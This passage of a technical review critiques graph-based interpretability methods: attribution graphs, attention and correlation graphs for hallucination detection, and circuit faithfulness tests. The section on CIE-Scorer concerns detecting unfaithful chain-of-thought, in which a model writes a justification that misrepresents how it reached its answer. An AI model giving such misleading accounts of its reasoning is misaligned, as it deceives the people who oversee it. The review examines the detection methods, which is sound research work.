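The comparison favours the GNN, which was trained on 500 labelled answers per dataset, while the model's self-evaluation was tested without any labelled examples. Suppose the model outputs "Yes" for almost every answer, but with 99% confidence when the answer is right and 70% when it is wrong. Its accuracy would be about 50%, although a cut-off of 85% would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Choosing a cut-off on the training answers would make the baseline much fairer.

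The paper and its appendix include no probe of the model's activations, no version of the GNN without edges, and no control for graph size. A full no-graph control would also have to remove the edge counts, the PageRank scores and the six statistics, because they all depend on the edges.

Graph size is a particular concern because several of the statistics depend on it. PageRank scores add up to 1, so they tend to fall as a graph grows. In a ring where each node points to the next, going from 10 to 20 nodes lowers the highest PageRank from 0.1 to 0.05. Longer texts also leave room for longer paths. A larger graph would therefore show two of the supposed signs of good reasoning even if the model processed each token in the same way. Size probably does not explain the whole pattern, since larger graphs are usually less dense and correct answers had denser graphs. But the GNN could easily use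 size, because the sum in its readout tends to grow with the number of nodes.

Other work gives mixed support to the idea that wrong answers have differently shaped graphs. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that measures such as path depth differ on average between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers about images. Averages alone do not show how well these measures would separate individual correct answers from hallucinated ones.

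*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a related idea, that models go wrong because they rely on irrelevant facts. The prompts contained linked facts, and the researchers knew which chain led to the answer. Attribution identified this chain almost equally well whether the model answered correctly or not, which shows that a model can draw on the right evidence and still give the wrong answer. The result may not carry over to Llama, which writes tokens one after another, while diffusion models refine many together.

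### Reweighting attention

Guo and colleagues then looked at 667 questions with both useful and distracting retrieved passages. In correct answers, more of the influence from question tokens stayed within the question, especially in the early layers. In wrong answers, more of it went to parts of the answer that came from the retrieved text. They inferred that the model fails when it uses the passages before properly processing the question.

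To act on this, they changed the model's attention weights while it answered:

- in the early layers, they multiplied attention among question tokens by 1.5
- in the same layers, they multiplied attention to the retrieved text by 0.5
- in the later layers, they multiplied the flow from the question to the generated tokens by 1.5

Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers. One question was which character a singer plays in the film *Country Strong*. The unmodified model stopped at the singer's name, Tim McGraw, while the modified one went on to name the character.

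The gain supports the hypothesis that the model pays too little attention to the question, but it hardly tests whether the graph is informative. The same three changes apply to every question regardless of its graph, and someone who had never seen an attribution graph could have suggested them. A better test would use the graph to predict something more specific, such as which answers the changes will correct or which tokens matter most for a given question.

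The experiment also did not compare the intervention with other ways of reweighting attention. Halving attention to the passages without strengthening attention to the question might work equally well, and so might a general change to the early layers. The researchers apparently used the same 667 questions to find the pattern and measure the improvement, since the two sets have the same name and size. Testing on new questions would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

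### Comparing the graph with the written reasoning

A chain of thought can be correct and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. For example, the model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful, a different sense of the word from the faithfulness of a circuit. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIE-Scorer, a method meant to detect unfaithful reasoning by comparing attribution graphs with the written steps.

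In each sentence, it first selects a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or what follows. Tracing only these tokens takes roughly half the memory that CRV needs. A GNN then turns each sentence's attribution graph into an "internal" vector. An "external" vector for the same sentence comes from averaging its activations in the model's 15th layer.

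The method next builds two graphs whose nodes are the sentences, one with the internal vectors and one with the external ones. In both, edges join consecutive sentences and sentences with similar vectors. The unfaithfulness score is the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two graphs, which measures how much their vectors and edges differ when the nodes are matched to make that difference as small as possible.

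Suppose there are two sentences. Their external vectors are the numbers 0 and 2, their internal vectors are 0 and 3, and the edges are identical. Matching each sentence with itself gives an average squared difference of (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. Matching them crosswise gives (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5, so the method uses the first matching. If vectors and edges count equally, the distance is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

Here are the accuracies for two of the four datasets. (The paper's two tables of results exchange the scores of the other two datasets.)

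| Method | Logic questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| CIE-Scorer | 69.0% | 78.0% |
| without the GNN | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| without edges between consecutive sentences | 63.0% | 75.0% |
| without edges between similar sentences | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| CRV | ran out of memory | 68.0% |
| A language model as judge | 52.9% | 61.1% |

Shen and colleagues removed edges between sentences, not between features, so these results do not show whether the edges of the attribution graphs help. Removing the whole GNN does not isolate the contribution of those edges either.

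It is also unclear whether a large distance means that the model's computation contradicts its text. Both sets of vectors come from inside the model. Training adjusts them so that the distance is small for reasoning labelled faithful and large for reasoning labelled unfaithful, so the distance could reflect any difference between the two groups. The labels come from people who judged the written reasoning against fixed criteria, such as whether it looked like a justification after the fact. They could not observe how the model reached its answer. High accuracy therefore means that CIE-Scorer agrees with these people, who may be wrong about the model.

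### Graphs of the text alone

Some graphs of reasoning are built from the text a model writes, not from its internals. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents CoT2Graph, in which the nodes are the written reasoning steps. A second language model labels the relation between each pair of steps, for example as an inference or a repetition. A GNN then predicts whether the final answer is correct, using the positions and connections of the steps but not their text.

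An edge in such a graph means that one step appears to depend on another, but the model that wrote the steps may have computed its answer quite differently. Banfi and colleagues also use a method that highlights the steps most important to a prediction, and they note that this explains the GNN and not the language model.

Their study does include the controls that are missing from the work on attribution graphs. These are the accuracies for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on difficult science questions:

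| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full GNN | 70.5% |
| Same kinds of features, without message passing | 68.4% |
| GNN with edges but no relation labels | 66.1% |
| Length of the reasoning only | 65.9% |
| Graph size, density and edge counts | 60.5% |

Length alone scores within five points of the full GNN. Message passing adds about two points, which is less than the variation between test splits. Without the relation labels that the second language model wrote on the edges, the GNN does no better than length, so most of its advantage depends on those labels. A GNN trained to find the faulty steps themselves in the same kind of graph recognised only about 8% of the steps that contained a clear error.

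## Graphs of attention and of correlated neuron activity

Attribution graphs need trained transcoders, but two other kinds of graph from the first section can be built using only values that a language model already computes. One connects tokens by attention, and the other connects neurons whose activity is correlated.

### Tokens joined by attention

Frasca and colleagues' hallucination detector, CHARM, treats every token of the prompt and the response as a node. It joins a token to an earlier one if at least one attention head, in any layer, gives the earlier token a score above a threshold τ, normally 0.05. For each head, the edge carries the head's score if it exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each edge carries 1,024 numbers. A node's features are the token's attention scores to itself and, in one version, its activations at one layer. CHARM omits edges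 between prompt tokens and marks whether each remaining edge leads to the prompt or to an earlier part of the response.

CHARM uses one to three rounds of message passing. In each round, a small network turns the earlier token's state, the edge's scores and the mark into a message for each edge. The later token averages its incoming messages, and another network combines this average with the token's own state. A final network then scores each response token, or uses the average of the states to score the whole response.

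Merging all layers into one graph loses the order in which tokens attend to each other. Suppose token C attends to token B only in layer 3, and B attends to token A only in layer 20. CHARM can pass a message from A through B to C, but in the language model nothing from A can reach C through B, because C reads from B 17 layers before B reads from A. CHARM could learn to discount such paths, since the edge features record the layers, but its design doesn't require it to.

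### Lookback Lens as a special case

Lookback Lens, a simpler detector by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues, assumes that a model is more likely to hallucinate when it attends to its own response instead of the documents in its prompt. For one head and one response token, let P be the average attention the head gives to each prompt token and R the average it gives to each response token so far. The head's lookback score is P/(P + R). If four prompt tokens receive 0.6 of the attention in total and two response tokens receive 0.4, then P = 0.15, R = 0.2 and the lookback score is 0.43. Logistic regression predicts hallucinations from the lookback scores of all heads.

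Frasca and colleagues prove that one round of message passing can approximate these scores to any precision. The messages must keep attention to the prompt separate from attention to the response. Let the mark m be 1 for a prompt token and 0 for a response token. An attention score α is never above 1, so

ReLU(α + m − 1)

equals α for a prompt token and 0 for a response token. Subtracting this from α gives the opposite. If each message contains both numbers and the mark, adding up the messages gives the total attention to each part and the number of tokens in it, which are 0.6, 0.4, 4 and 2 in the example. The update network then only has to compute (0.6/4) / (0.6/4 + 0.4/2). A large enough network can approximate this function over a limited range, so the proof sets a maximum length for the prompt and the response.

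The proof assumes that τ is 0 and that messages are summed, whereas the tested version uses a threshold and averages them. The threshold can remove attention that Lookback Lens would count. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 prompt tokens, each token gets 0.001, and CHARM would replace all of these scores with 0.

### How well CHARM detects hallucinations

Frasca and colleagues tested CHARM on five datasets. For the first two, it scored single tokens written by Llama-2-7B. For the others, it scored whole responses by Mistral-7B. These are the AUROC scores:

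| Dataset | Task | Best other method | CHARM, attention only | CHARM, attention and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | answering questions from a document | 0.730, activation probe | 0.748 | 0.722 |
| CNN | summarising news | 0.744, Lookback Lens | 0.754 | 0.709 |
| Movies | recalling facts | 0.786, neighbour average | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| WinoBias | working out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.766, activation probe | 0.704 | 0.778 |
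| Math | arithmetic reasoning | 0.781, activation probe | 0.765 | 0.808 |

The neighbour average is a simplified version of CHARM. It averages a token's self-attention with that of the tokens it attends to, then applies logistic regression.

A version of CHARM has the highest score on every dataset, but the best version varies by dataset. With attention alone, CHARM scores lower than the activation probe on WinoBias and Math. Adding activations makes it score lower than the probe on NQ. Frasca and colleagues suspect that activations add little useful information when the facts are in the prompt, and that the GNN then learns accidental patterns from the activations.

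CHARM is also fast, taking about 0.0001 seconds per answer on Movies once the language model has produced the answer. Semantic entropy, which generates ten more answers and measures how much their meanings differ, took 5.9 seconds and reached an AUROC of only 0.701.

### What the attention edges add

As the first section reported, removing the edges lowers CHARM's AUROC, by 0.046 on CNN and 0.011 on Math. (The full model in the Math comparison uses activations from a later layer than the one in the table.)

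On CNN, Lookback Lens scores 0.744, which is higher than the control. It uses attention between tokens, summarized as two averages per head, but passes no messages. So those averages are enough to get most of the 0.046 that CHARM gains from its edges, and learned message passing may account for only about 0.010. On NQ, CHARM's lead over Lookback Lens is larger, at 0.029.

On Math, the control has no edges but still beats every method except the full CHARM, so CHARM's lead there comes mostly from how it processes each token's activations and self-attention. The gain from the edges is not much larger than the control's standard deviation across three training runs (0.007).

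CHARM also needs surprisingly few edges. On NQ, Frasca and colleagues varied the threshold and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, for which the best other method scored 0.362:

| Threshold τ | Edges per graph | Memory | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,119 | 23 MB | 0.384 |
| 0.1 | 7,459 | 60 MB | 0.410 |
| 0.05 | 14,884 | 104 MB | 0.403 |
| 0.01 | 58,999 | 363 MB | 0.403 |
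| 0.001 | 197,785 | 1,177 MB | 0.401 |

An attention head's scores for one token add up to 1, so at most one of them can exceed 0.5. CHARM does nearly as well with only the connections that score above 0.5, less than 1% of the possible edges, as with the full graph. Either the weaker connections contain little extra information about hallucinations, or CHARM can't use what they contain.

CHARM transfers poorly between datasets. When trained on NQ and tested on CNN, it scored 0.641, compared with 0.686 for Lookback Lens and 0.634 for the activation probe. When trained on CNN and tested on NQ, it scored 0.655, compared with 0.620 for Lookback Lens and 0.638 for the probe. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, because both datasets use the same language model and put the relevant facts in the prompt. CHARM transferred better to longer texts. When trained on CNN examples of up to about 1,200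 tokens and tested on longer ones, it scored 0.745, slightly above Lookback Lens at 0.739.

### Why attention is not influence

An attention head's output for token i is

o(i) = Σ α(i, j) · v(j), summed over the tokens j up to i

where α(i, j) is the attention score and v(j) is what the head would copy from token j, called its value vector. A high score therefore has little effect if the value vector is short. For example, suppose value vectors have only one coordinate. A head gives token A a score of 0.8 and token B a score of 0.2, and their values are −0.1 and 4.4. The output is −0.08 + 0.88 = 0.8. Token A gets four times as much attention as B but only lowers the output slightly.

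Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure a token's share of the output as

c(i, j) = α(i, j) · ( ‖v(j)‖ / ‖o(i)‖ ) · cos( v(j), o(i) )

The cosine is 1 if the value vector points in the same direction as the output and −1 if it points in the opposite direction. The shares add up to 1. In the example, they are −0.1 for A and 1.1 for B.

Tokens like A are common. A head's scores must add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to copy. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the spare attention goes to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. Such tokens are called attention sinks. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention scores explained only 5.5% of the variance in the shares. This rose to 44.9% when they excluded the first token, and to 83.4% when they also multiplied each score by the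 cosine. Setting the value vectors of the tokens with the largest shares to zero harmed the model's predictions more than doing the same to the tokens with the most attention.

Sinks can affect the output despite their short value vectors, so deleting the edges to them would not solve the problem. Setting the first token's value vectors to zero made Llama's predictions worse. These vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that they cancel the combined effect of many small, unimportant attention scores.

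The same attention pattern can also have different effects in different models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process both images and text. In models where every layer can attend to the whole input, sinks within the image received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size and did affect the output.

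CHARM's edges contain no value vectors, so they are the same in both cases. One could multiply each attention score by the length of its value vector, which *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) compares with using raw attention. This would correct for short vectors, but not for vectors that point in opposite directions.

El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, studied transformers whose input was a graph. When every node could attend to every other, the learned attention did not tend to follow the input graph. On some tasks, models with different designs performed similarly but had quite different attention patterns.

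### Predicting from attention sinks

Attention can help detect hallucinations even where it has little influence on the output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) uses SinkProbe, a much simpler detector than CHARM. For each head, SinkProbe computes the average attention each token receives from later tokens, keeps only the few highest averages and gives them to logistic regression. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of language model and dataset when compared with six other attention-based methods, which did not include CHARM.

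Their analysis also explains the method in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025), which treats each head's attention as a graph and uses the largest eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix that can reveal features such as bottlenecks. Because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, this matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each entry is the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. The eigenvalues therefore don't show which token attends to which.

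In a comparison by Frasca and colleagues, this method scored 0.741 on WinoBias, better than the attention-only version of CHARM at 0.704. But it did worse on Movies (0.729 against 0.803) and Math (0.736 against 0.765), so CHARM's richer description of attention seems to help on some tasks.

It is less clear why sinks predict hallucinations. Binkowski and colleagues associate sinks in the generated text with hallucination because the model is then attending to its own words. *TDGNet* (2026), which applies attention graphs to diffusion language models, includes a baseline based on nearly the opposite idea, that well-supported tokens attract attention and hallucinated ones are ignored. The two ideas concern different kinds of models, and either pattern could help predict hallucinations without causing them.

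### Neurons joined by correlation

Zheng and colleagues build graphs in which the "neurons" are the coordinates of a model's hidden state at one layer, such as the 768 coordinates in the smallest GPT-2. The edges are Pearson correlations, which range from −1 to 1. Each text has 256 to 1,024 tokens.

Zheng and colleagues made about 10,000 such graphs for each model and used 80% of them to train probes. The main task was to predict the model's perplexity on the text, which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Their main probes were not GNNs. They listed all the correlations in a fixed order and gave them to a linear model or a small MLP. Other probes used activations instead. The table shows R², the share of the variance in perplexity that each probe explained on new texts:

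| Model | Activations, linear | Activations, MLP | Correlations, linear | Correlations, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Keeping only the strongest 10% of the edges barely changed the results. With 1%, R² was still above 0.6. Correlations also did better at predicting the year of an artwork or the location of a place from a text about it, but by a smaller margin. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best R² for years was 0.55 against 0.46, and for locations it was 0.71 against 0.64.

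Using a GNN mainly reduces the number of parameters in the probe. Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 neurons per layer, so a linear probe would need a coefficient for each of about 26 million correlations. The GNN instead learns a starting vector for each neuron and uses the same message function for all of them. Sparse graphs allowed Zheng and colleagues to apply graph probing to models with up to 14 billion parameters.

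### Do correlations contain more information?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a network's "topology", meaning its pattern of correlations, contains much richer information about its performance than its activations do. But the correlations are computed from the activations, so they can't contain information that the full set of activations lacks. The last layer's activations determine the model's probabilities for every possible next token, and these probabilities, together with the text, are enough to calculate the perplexity exactly. If activation probes do badly, it is probably because they receive too brief a summary of the activations.

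For GPT-2, a summary with one value per neuron has 768 numbers, whereas the correlation matrix has 589,824, or 294,528 without duplicates and the diagonal. Even 1% of the matrix is about 5,900 entries, nearly eight times the number of neurons. The test scores are still valid because the probes predicted perplexity on new texts, but the larger input makes the comparison uneven. A fairer baseline would predict the model's loss at each token from that token's activations, then average the predictions over the text. It would use the same activations without computing any correlations.

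Text length is another possible explanation. Later tokens have more context and are usually easier to predict, so longer texts should tend to have lower perplexity. Length also affects the correlations. If two neurons are unrelated and their values at different tokens are independent, their measured correlation typically differs from 0 by about 0.06 with 256 tokens and 0.03 with 1,024. A probe could therefore estimate length from how widely the correlations vary. A baseline that uses only the number of tokens would show how much length matters.

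The graphs may also describe the text more than the model. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained two GNNs to match graphs that different models produced for the same text. On new texts, the score for matching GPT-2 with Qwen2.5 was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The correlations in such different models must therefore contain much of the same information about the text. Some texts are hard for every language model, so a probe could predict perplexity by recognising the kind of text. One could test this by predicting GPT-2's perplexity from Pythia's graphs. If that worked as well as using GPT-2's own graphs, the correlations would reveal little about GPT-2 in particular.

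### Common causes and the choice of coordinates

The neurons in one of these graphs correlate without affecting one another, like h1 and h2 in the small network. They all belong to the same hidden state, so when two neurons correlate, it is because of shared causes, such as earlier components that write to both or a passage of computer code that activates both.

A single unusual token can also dominate a correlation. Suppose one neuron has the values 100, 1, 2, 1, 2 on five tokens and another has 50, 2, 1, 2, 1. Their correlation is 0.999, but without the first token it is −1. This could happen in practice because attention sinks often have unusually large hidden states, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone note. Neurons that are very active on the first token could all seem strongly connected even if they behave differently on the rest of the text.

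The graph also depends on the choice of coordinates. As the section on weight graphs explained, one can rotate the residual stream of some transformers and adjust the weights so that the output stays the same. Suppose two coordinates u and w are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (u + w)/√2 and (u − w)/√2. Each has a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The rotation adds an edge to the graph, although the model still computes the same function.

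### Disabling hub neurons

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the most connected neurons, which they call hubs, matter to the model. They identified the 50 neurons with the strongest connections in the average graph of two Qwen2.5 models. Nearly 40 of these were hubs for every text in the dataset.

They then set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer (about nine of 896 in the smallest model) to zero while five Qwen2.5 models answered MMLU questions. Disabling random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, while disabling hubs lowered it by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest. Disabling the most active neurons lowered accuracy by at least 20%, but always by less than disabling hubs.

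These are probably relative drops. The 1.5-billion-parameter model normally answers around 60% of the questions correctly, and its drop was 57.5%. A relative drop of that size leaves it at about 25%, which is what guessing achieves on questions with four options.

The experiment shows that the model depends on its hubs and that correlations are a good way to find them. It doesn't show that the model uses the correlations themselves, because setting a neuron to zero removes everything the neuron does. The hubs are also stable. If the same neurons are hubs for easy and hard texts, the probe cannot be identifying hard texts by which neurons are hubs, although it might be using the exact strengths of their connections.

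The connections were more useful for pruning. Disabling the least connected 25% of neurons in one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model left it with over 51% accuracy, compared with 30% for an established method based on activations.

### Correlation graphs in vision-language models

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, apply the same idea to models that answer questions about images. They correlate neurons across image and text tokens and keep at most the strongest 20% of the edges. Their main probe is a graph convolutional network, a type of GNN, that receives only each neuron's identity and the correlations, not the activations.

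As in the first section's worked example, every graph starts with the same node states, so only the edges can distinguish one input from another, and a no-graph control would add nothing. A more informative test is whether a simpler model can use the same correlations equally well. He et al. compared the GNN with a linear probe on three vision-language models and six datasets. The GNN was more accurate in 15 of the 18 comparisons: all 12 with InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, but only three of six with LLaVA-1.5.

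| Dataset | InternVL3: linear, GNN | Qwen2.5-VL: linear, GNN | LLaVA-1.5: linear, GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple generated scenes) | 0.980, 0.993 | 0.920, 0.963 | 0.602, 0.679 |
| TDIUC (recognising sports) | 0.884, 0.965 | 0.943, 0.976 | 0.971, 0.954 |
| MMMU (exam questions) | 0.293, 0.321 | 0.293, 0.336 | 0.314, 0.279 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 0.549, 0.592 | 0.544, 0.565 | 0.647, 0.592 |

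Most of the differences are small, and both probes do poorly on harder questions such as those in MMMU. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because He and colleagues report the best test result from any point in training.

In a test on hallucinations, the GNN was 79% to 91% accurate, compared with at most 66% for probes that used only the average word vector or the length of the text. The probes' lower accuracy makes it less likely that the GNN relies on simple properties of the text. But the test included no activation probe, so it doesn't show whether correlations are better than activations for this purpose.

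He and colleagues also tried to test a single edge. In a strongly connected pair of neurons, they replaced one neuron's activation with its partner's, a random value, or the negative of its partner's. Copying the partner did little harm, random values did more, and the negative did the most. They concluded that the relation between the two neurons matters, not only the neurons themselves.

The size of each change could explain the same result. If two positively correlated neurons have values of 2 and 1.9, replacing the first value with the second changes it by 0.1, while replacing it with the negative of the second changes it by 3.9. The larger change should do more harm even if the model never compares the two neurons. A better test would include random changes of the same size as each replacement.

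## Causal tests of whether a graph matches the network

In the made-up Dallas graph, removing the "Texas" feature should switch off "say Austin" and lower the logit for "Austin". A researcher has to change the feature in the real model and run the rest of the model to see whether this happens. This is a fairly weak causal test, because it checks only the effects the researcher thought to measure. Stronger tests check whether a circuit produces the behaviour without the rest of the network, whether the method that found it can recover a known mechanism, and whether a stated algorithm still predicts the output after someone swaps intermediate values between inputs.

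### Interventions on attribution graphs

To suppress a feature, Ameisen and colleagues multiply its activation by a factor such as −1 and adjust the MLP outputs that the feature writes to. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding the change at every layer could count part of the effect twice, because a change in layer 2 may already alter what layer 3 does. They therefore choose a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs there at values computed beforehand. After that range, the model runs normally, except that its attention patterns stay as they were.

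One test used the sum 36 + 59. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit of the answer and for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened the last-digit path, left the size path mostly intact and changed the answer from 95 to 98. The new last digit matches that of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining digit twice. But suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, not the 92 that this explanation predicts.

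Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how the downstream features changed. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72. Influence summed over all paths also predicted the change in the model's output better than direct edges alone or the feature's activation did.

Some of this agreement follows from how the edges are calculated. The edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" was a product of a decoder vector, frozen attention and an encoder vector. If the experiment also freezes attention, and changes every layer up to the one where "say Austin" reads its input, the same arithmetic determines the result, and the input must fall by 6. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The informative results are the later effects on the features and logits that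 "say Austin" influences.

The case studies are also coarse tests. They usually change whole supernodes, sometimes by much more than switching them off would, and apply the change over the range of layers where it has the largest effect. They can confirm the direction of an effect but are weak evidence of its size.

A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement model, then compare the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, a prediction of (0.8, 0.6) gives both numbers if the true change is (1, 0). The errors compound over further layers, and the predicted sizes become inaccurate much faster than the directions. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they improve the replacement and completeness scores.

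### Is the circuit enough, and is it needed?

A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Mueller and colleagues measure this with the normalised faithfulness score

f = ( m(circuit) − m(empty) ) / ( m(model) − m(empty) )

where m is a measure of the behaviour, such as a difference in logits, and "empty" means that every edge is ablated. If the model scores 4, the empty circuit −1 and the circuit 3, then f = 4/5 = 0.8.

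The result depends on what replaces the missing signals. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, mean ablation with their average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation with their values on one other input. In the small network, take the circuit x1 → h1 → y and the clean input (2, 1), for which the full network outputs 6:

| The other edges carry | Empty circuit | Circuit | f |
|---|---|---|---|
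| zeros | 0 | 12 | 2.00 |
| averages over (0, 1) and (1, 3) | −2.5 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| values from (0, 1) | −1 | 8 | 1.29 |

The same circuit therefore recovers 71% of the behaviour or 200% of it.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found similar variation in real circuits. The researchers who first mapped the IOI circuit by hand had mean-ablated whole components at specific tokens and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Ablating edges instead raised the median well above 100%, although edge ablation matches the original hypothesis best. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and some combinations of choices gave scores below 0.

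The score depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%, but averaging the two prompts' percentages gives 288%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

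Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. The correct completion of every IOI prompt is a name, so mean and resample ablation over such prompts preserve the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to select the right one. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must also compute that a name is needed.

To test whether a circuit is needed, one reverses the procedure by ablating the circuit, leaving the rest of the network alone and checking whether the behaviour disappears. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. In the earlier OR gate, y = min(1, h1 + h2), the path through h1 is enough to keep y at 1, but removing it changes nothing because h2 also keeps y at 1. A circuit can therefore be important even if removing it changes nothing. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about their graphs, where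 several mechanisms often contribute in parallel.

### Choosing between circuits

A biased score could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of 100 prompts, then checked on 100 others how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. (For comparing years, they counted valid answers instead.)

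With resampling in both steps, the faithfulness score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on which of four search methods had found the circuits in pretrained language models. Choosing the circuit with the better score led to an average loss of only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Each circuit ran with three alternative prompts per test prompt, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is three answers out of 300. Many of the misranked pairs may be near-ties.

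In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made random edits to a published circuit for comparing years. The score was higher for the worse of two edited circuits in 4.4% of pairs with resampling ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation, and the average loss in the latter cases was 25.5 points. But the answer check still used resampling, so this result partly reflects disagreement between the two kinds of ablation.

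Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the altered signals that a circuit receives during the test. They took 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts and restored the model's original signals on some of the excluded edges. They tried up to 50 random selections of edges per pair, and for 96 pairs they found one that corrected the ranking on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough. The rankings therefore depend on the replaced signals. But the answer check replaces signals too, so it can't be used to determine which circuit is closer to the intact model's mechanism.

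### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers can build networks for which the correct graph is known, unlike language models. These networks can test a method for producing graphs, but they can't show whether a particular graph of a language model is correct.

One test program from Tracr, the compiler behind the planted circuits described earlier, outputs at each token the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. The program needs each token's position, which an edge carries from the input to an attention head. Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Resampling leaves the positions intact because they are the same in every input, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation erases them and makes the edge essential.

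This explains the mixed results for ACDC on compiled networks. The ground-truth circuits assumed zero ablation, but ACDC used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues changed the ground truth to match, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuits of both test programs perfectly. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning with zero ablation also recovers both perfectly. The two programs are now too easy to show which of these methods is better.

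Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no features are in superposition. The networks in *InterpBench* have more ordinary weights because Gupta and colleagues train them to contain the circuit, using strict interchange intervention training. They assign each step of the program to a component of the network. They then run the program on one input, but replace one step's value with the value it takes on a second input. They do the same in the network with the assigned component, and train the network so that its output matches the program's.

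Swapping only the values of components assigned to program steps can miss other components that affect the output. Suppose the program computes p = 3x and then y = p + 2. A network could have a component A = 3x for the first step and two unassigned components, B = x and C = −x, and output A + B + C + 2. If both run on x = 1 but p and A take their values from x = 2, both output 8, so the network passes. But B and C also affect the network's output, since giving only B its value from x = 2 changes the result from 5 to 6. The strict version also swaps the values of unassigned components and penalises any change in the output, so B and C would have to be removed.

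The benchmark contains 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. On an early subset, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns a mask over nodes, EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

Another approach is to make the network itself easier to read. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues described weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a circuit has far fewer edges to explain. Researchers still don't know the mechanism in advance, so the circuit has to pass the tests in this section. A clear circuit in a sparse transformer also doesn't show how an ordinary transformer does the same task. Training may find a different solution when few connections are available, and an ordinary transformer can spread the work over many overlapping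 features. To extend the result to an ordinary model, researchers would have to intervene on that model and find the effects that the sparse circuit predicts.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' MIB combines both kinds of test. It measures faithfulness in four language models, where the true circuits are unknown, and edge recovery in a network trained to contain an IOI circuit. It fixes the alternative prompts so that all methods have the same task. The table gives some of its results, including those Arad and colleagues report from the November 2025 competition. The first column of scores is an AUROC. The others measure distance from perfect faithfulness, so lower is better.

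| Method | Known circuit: AUROC | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
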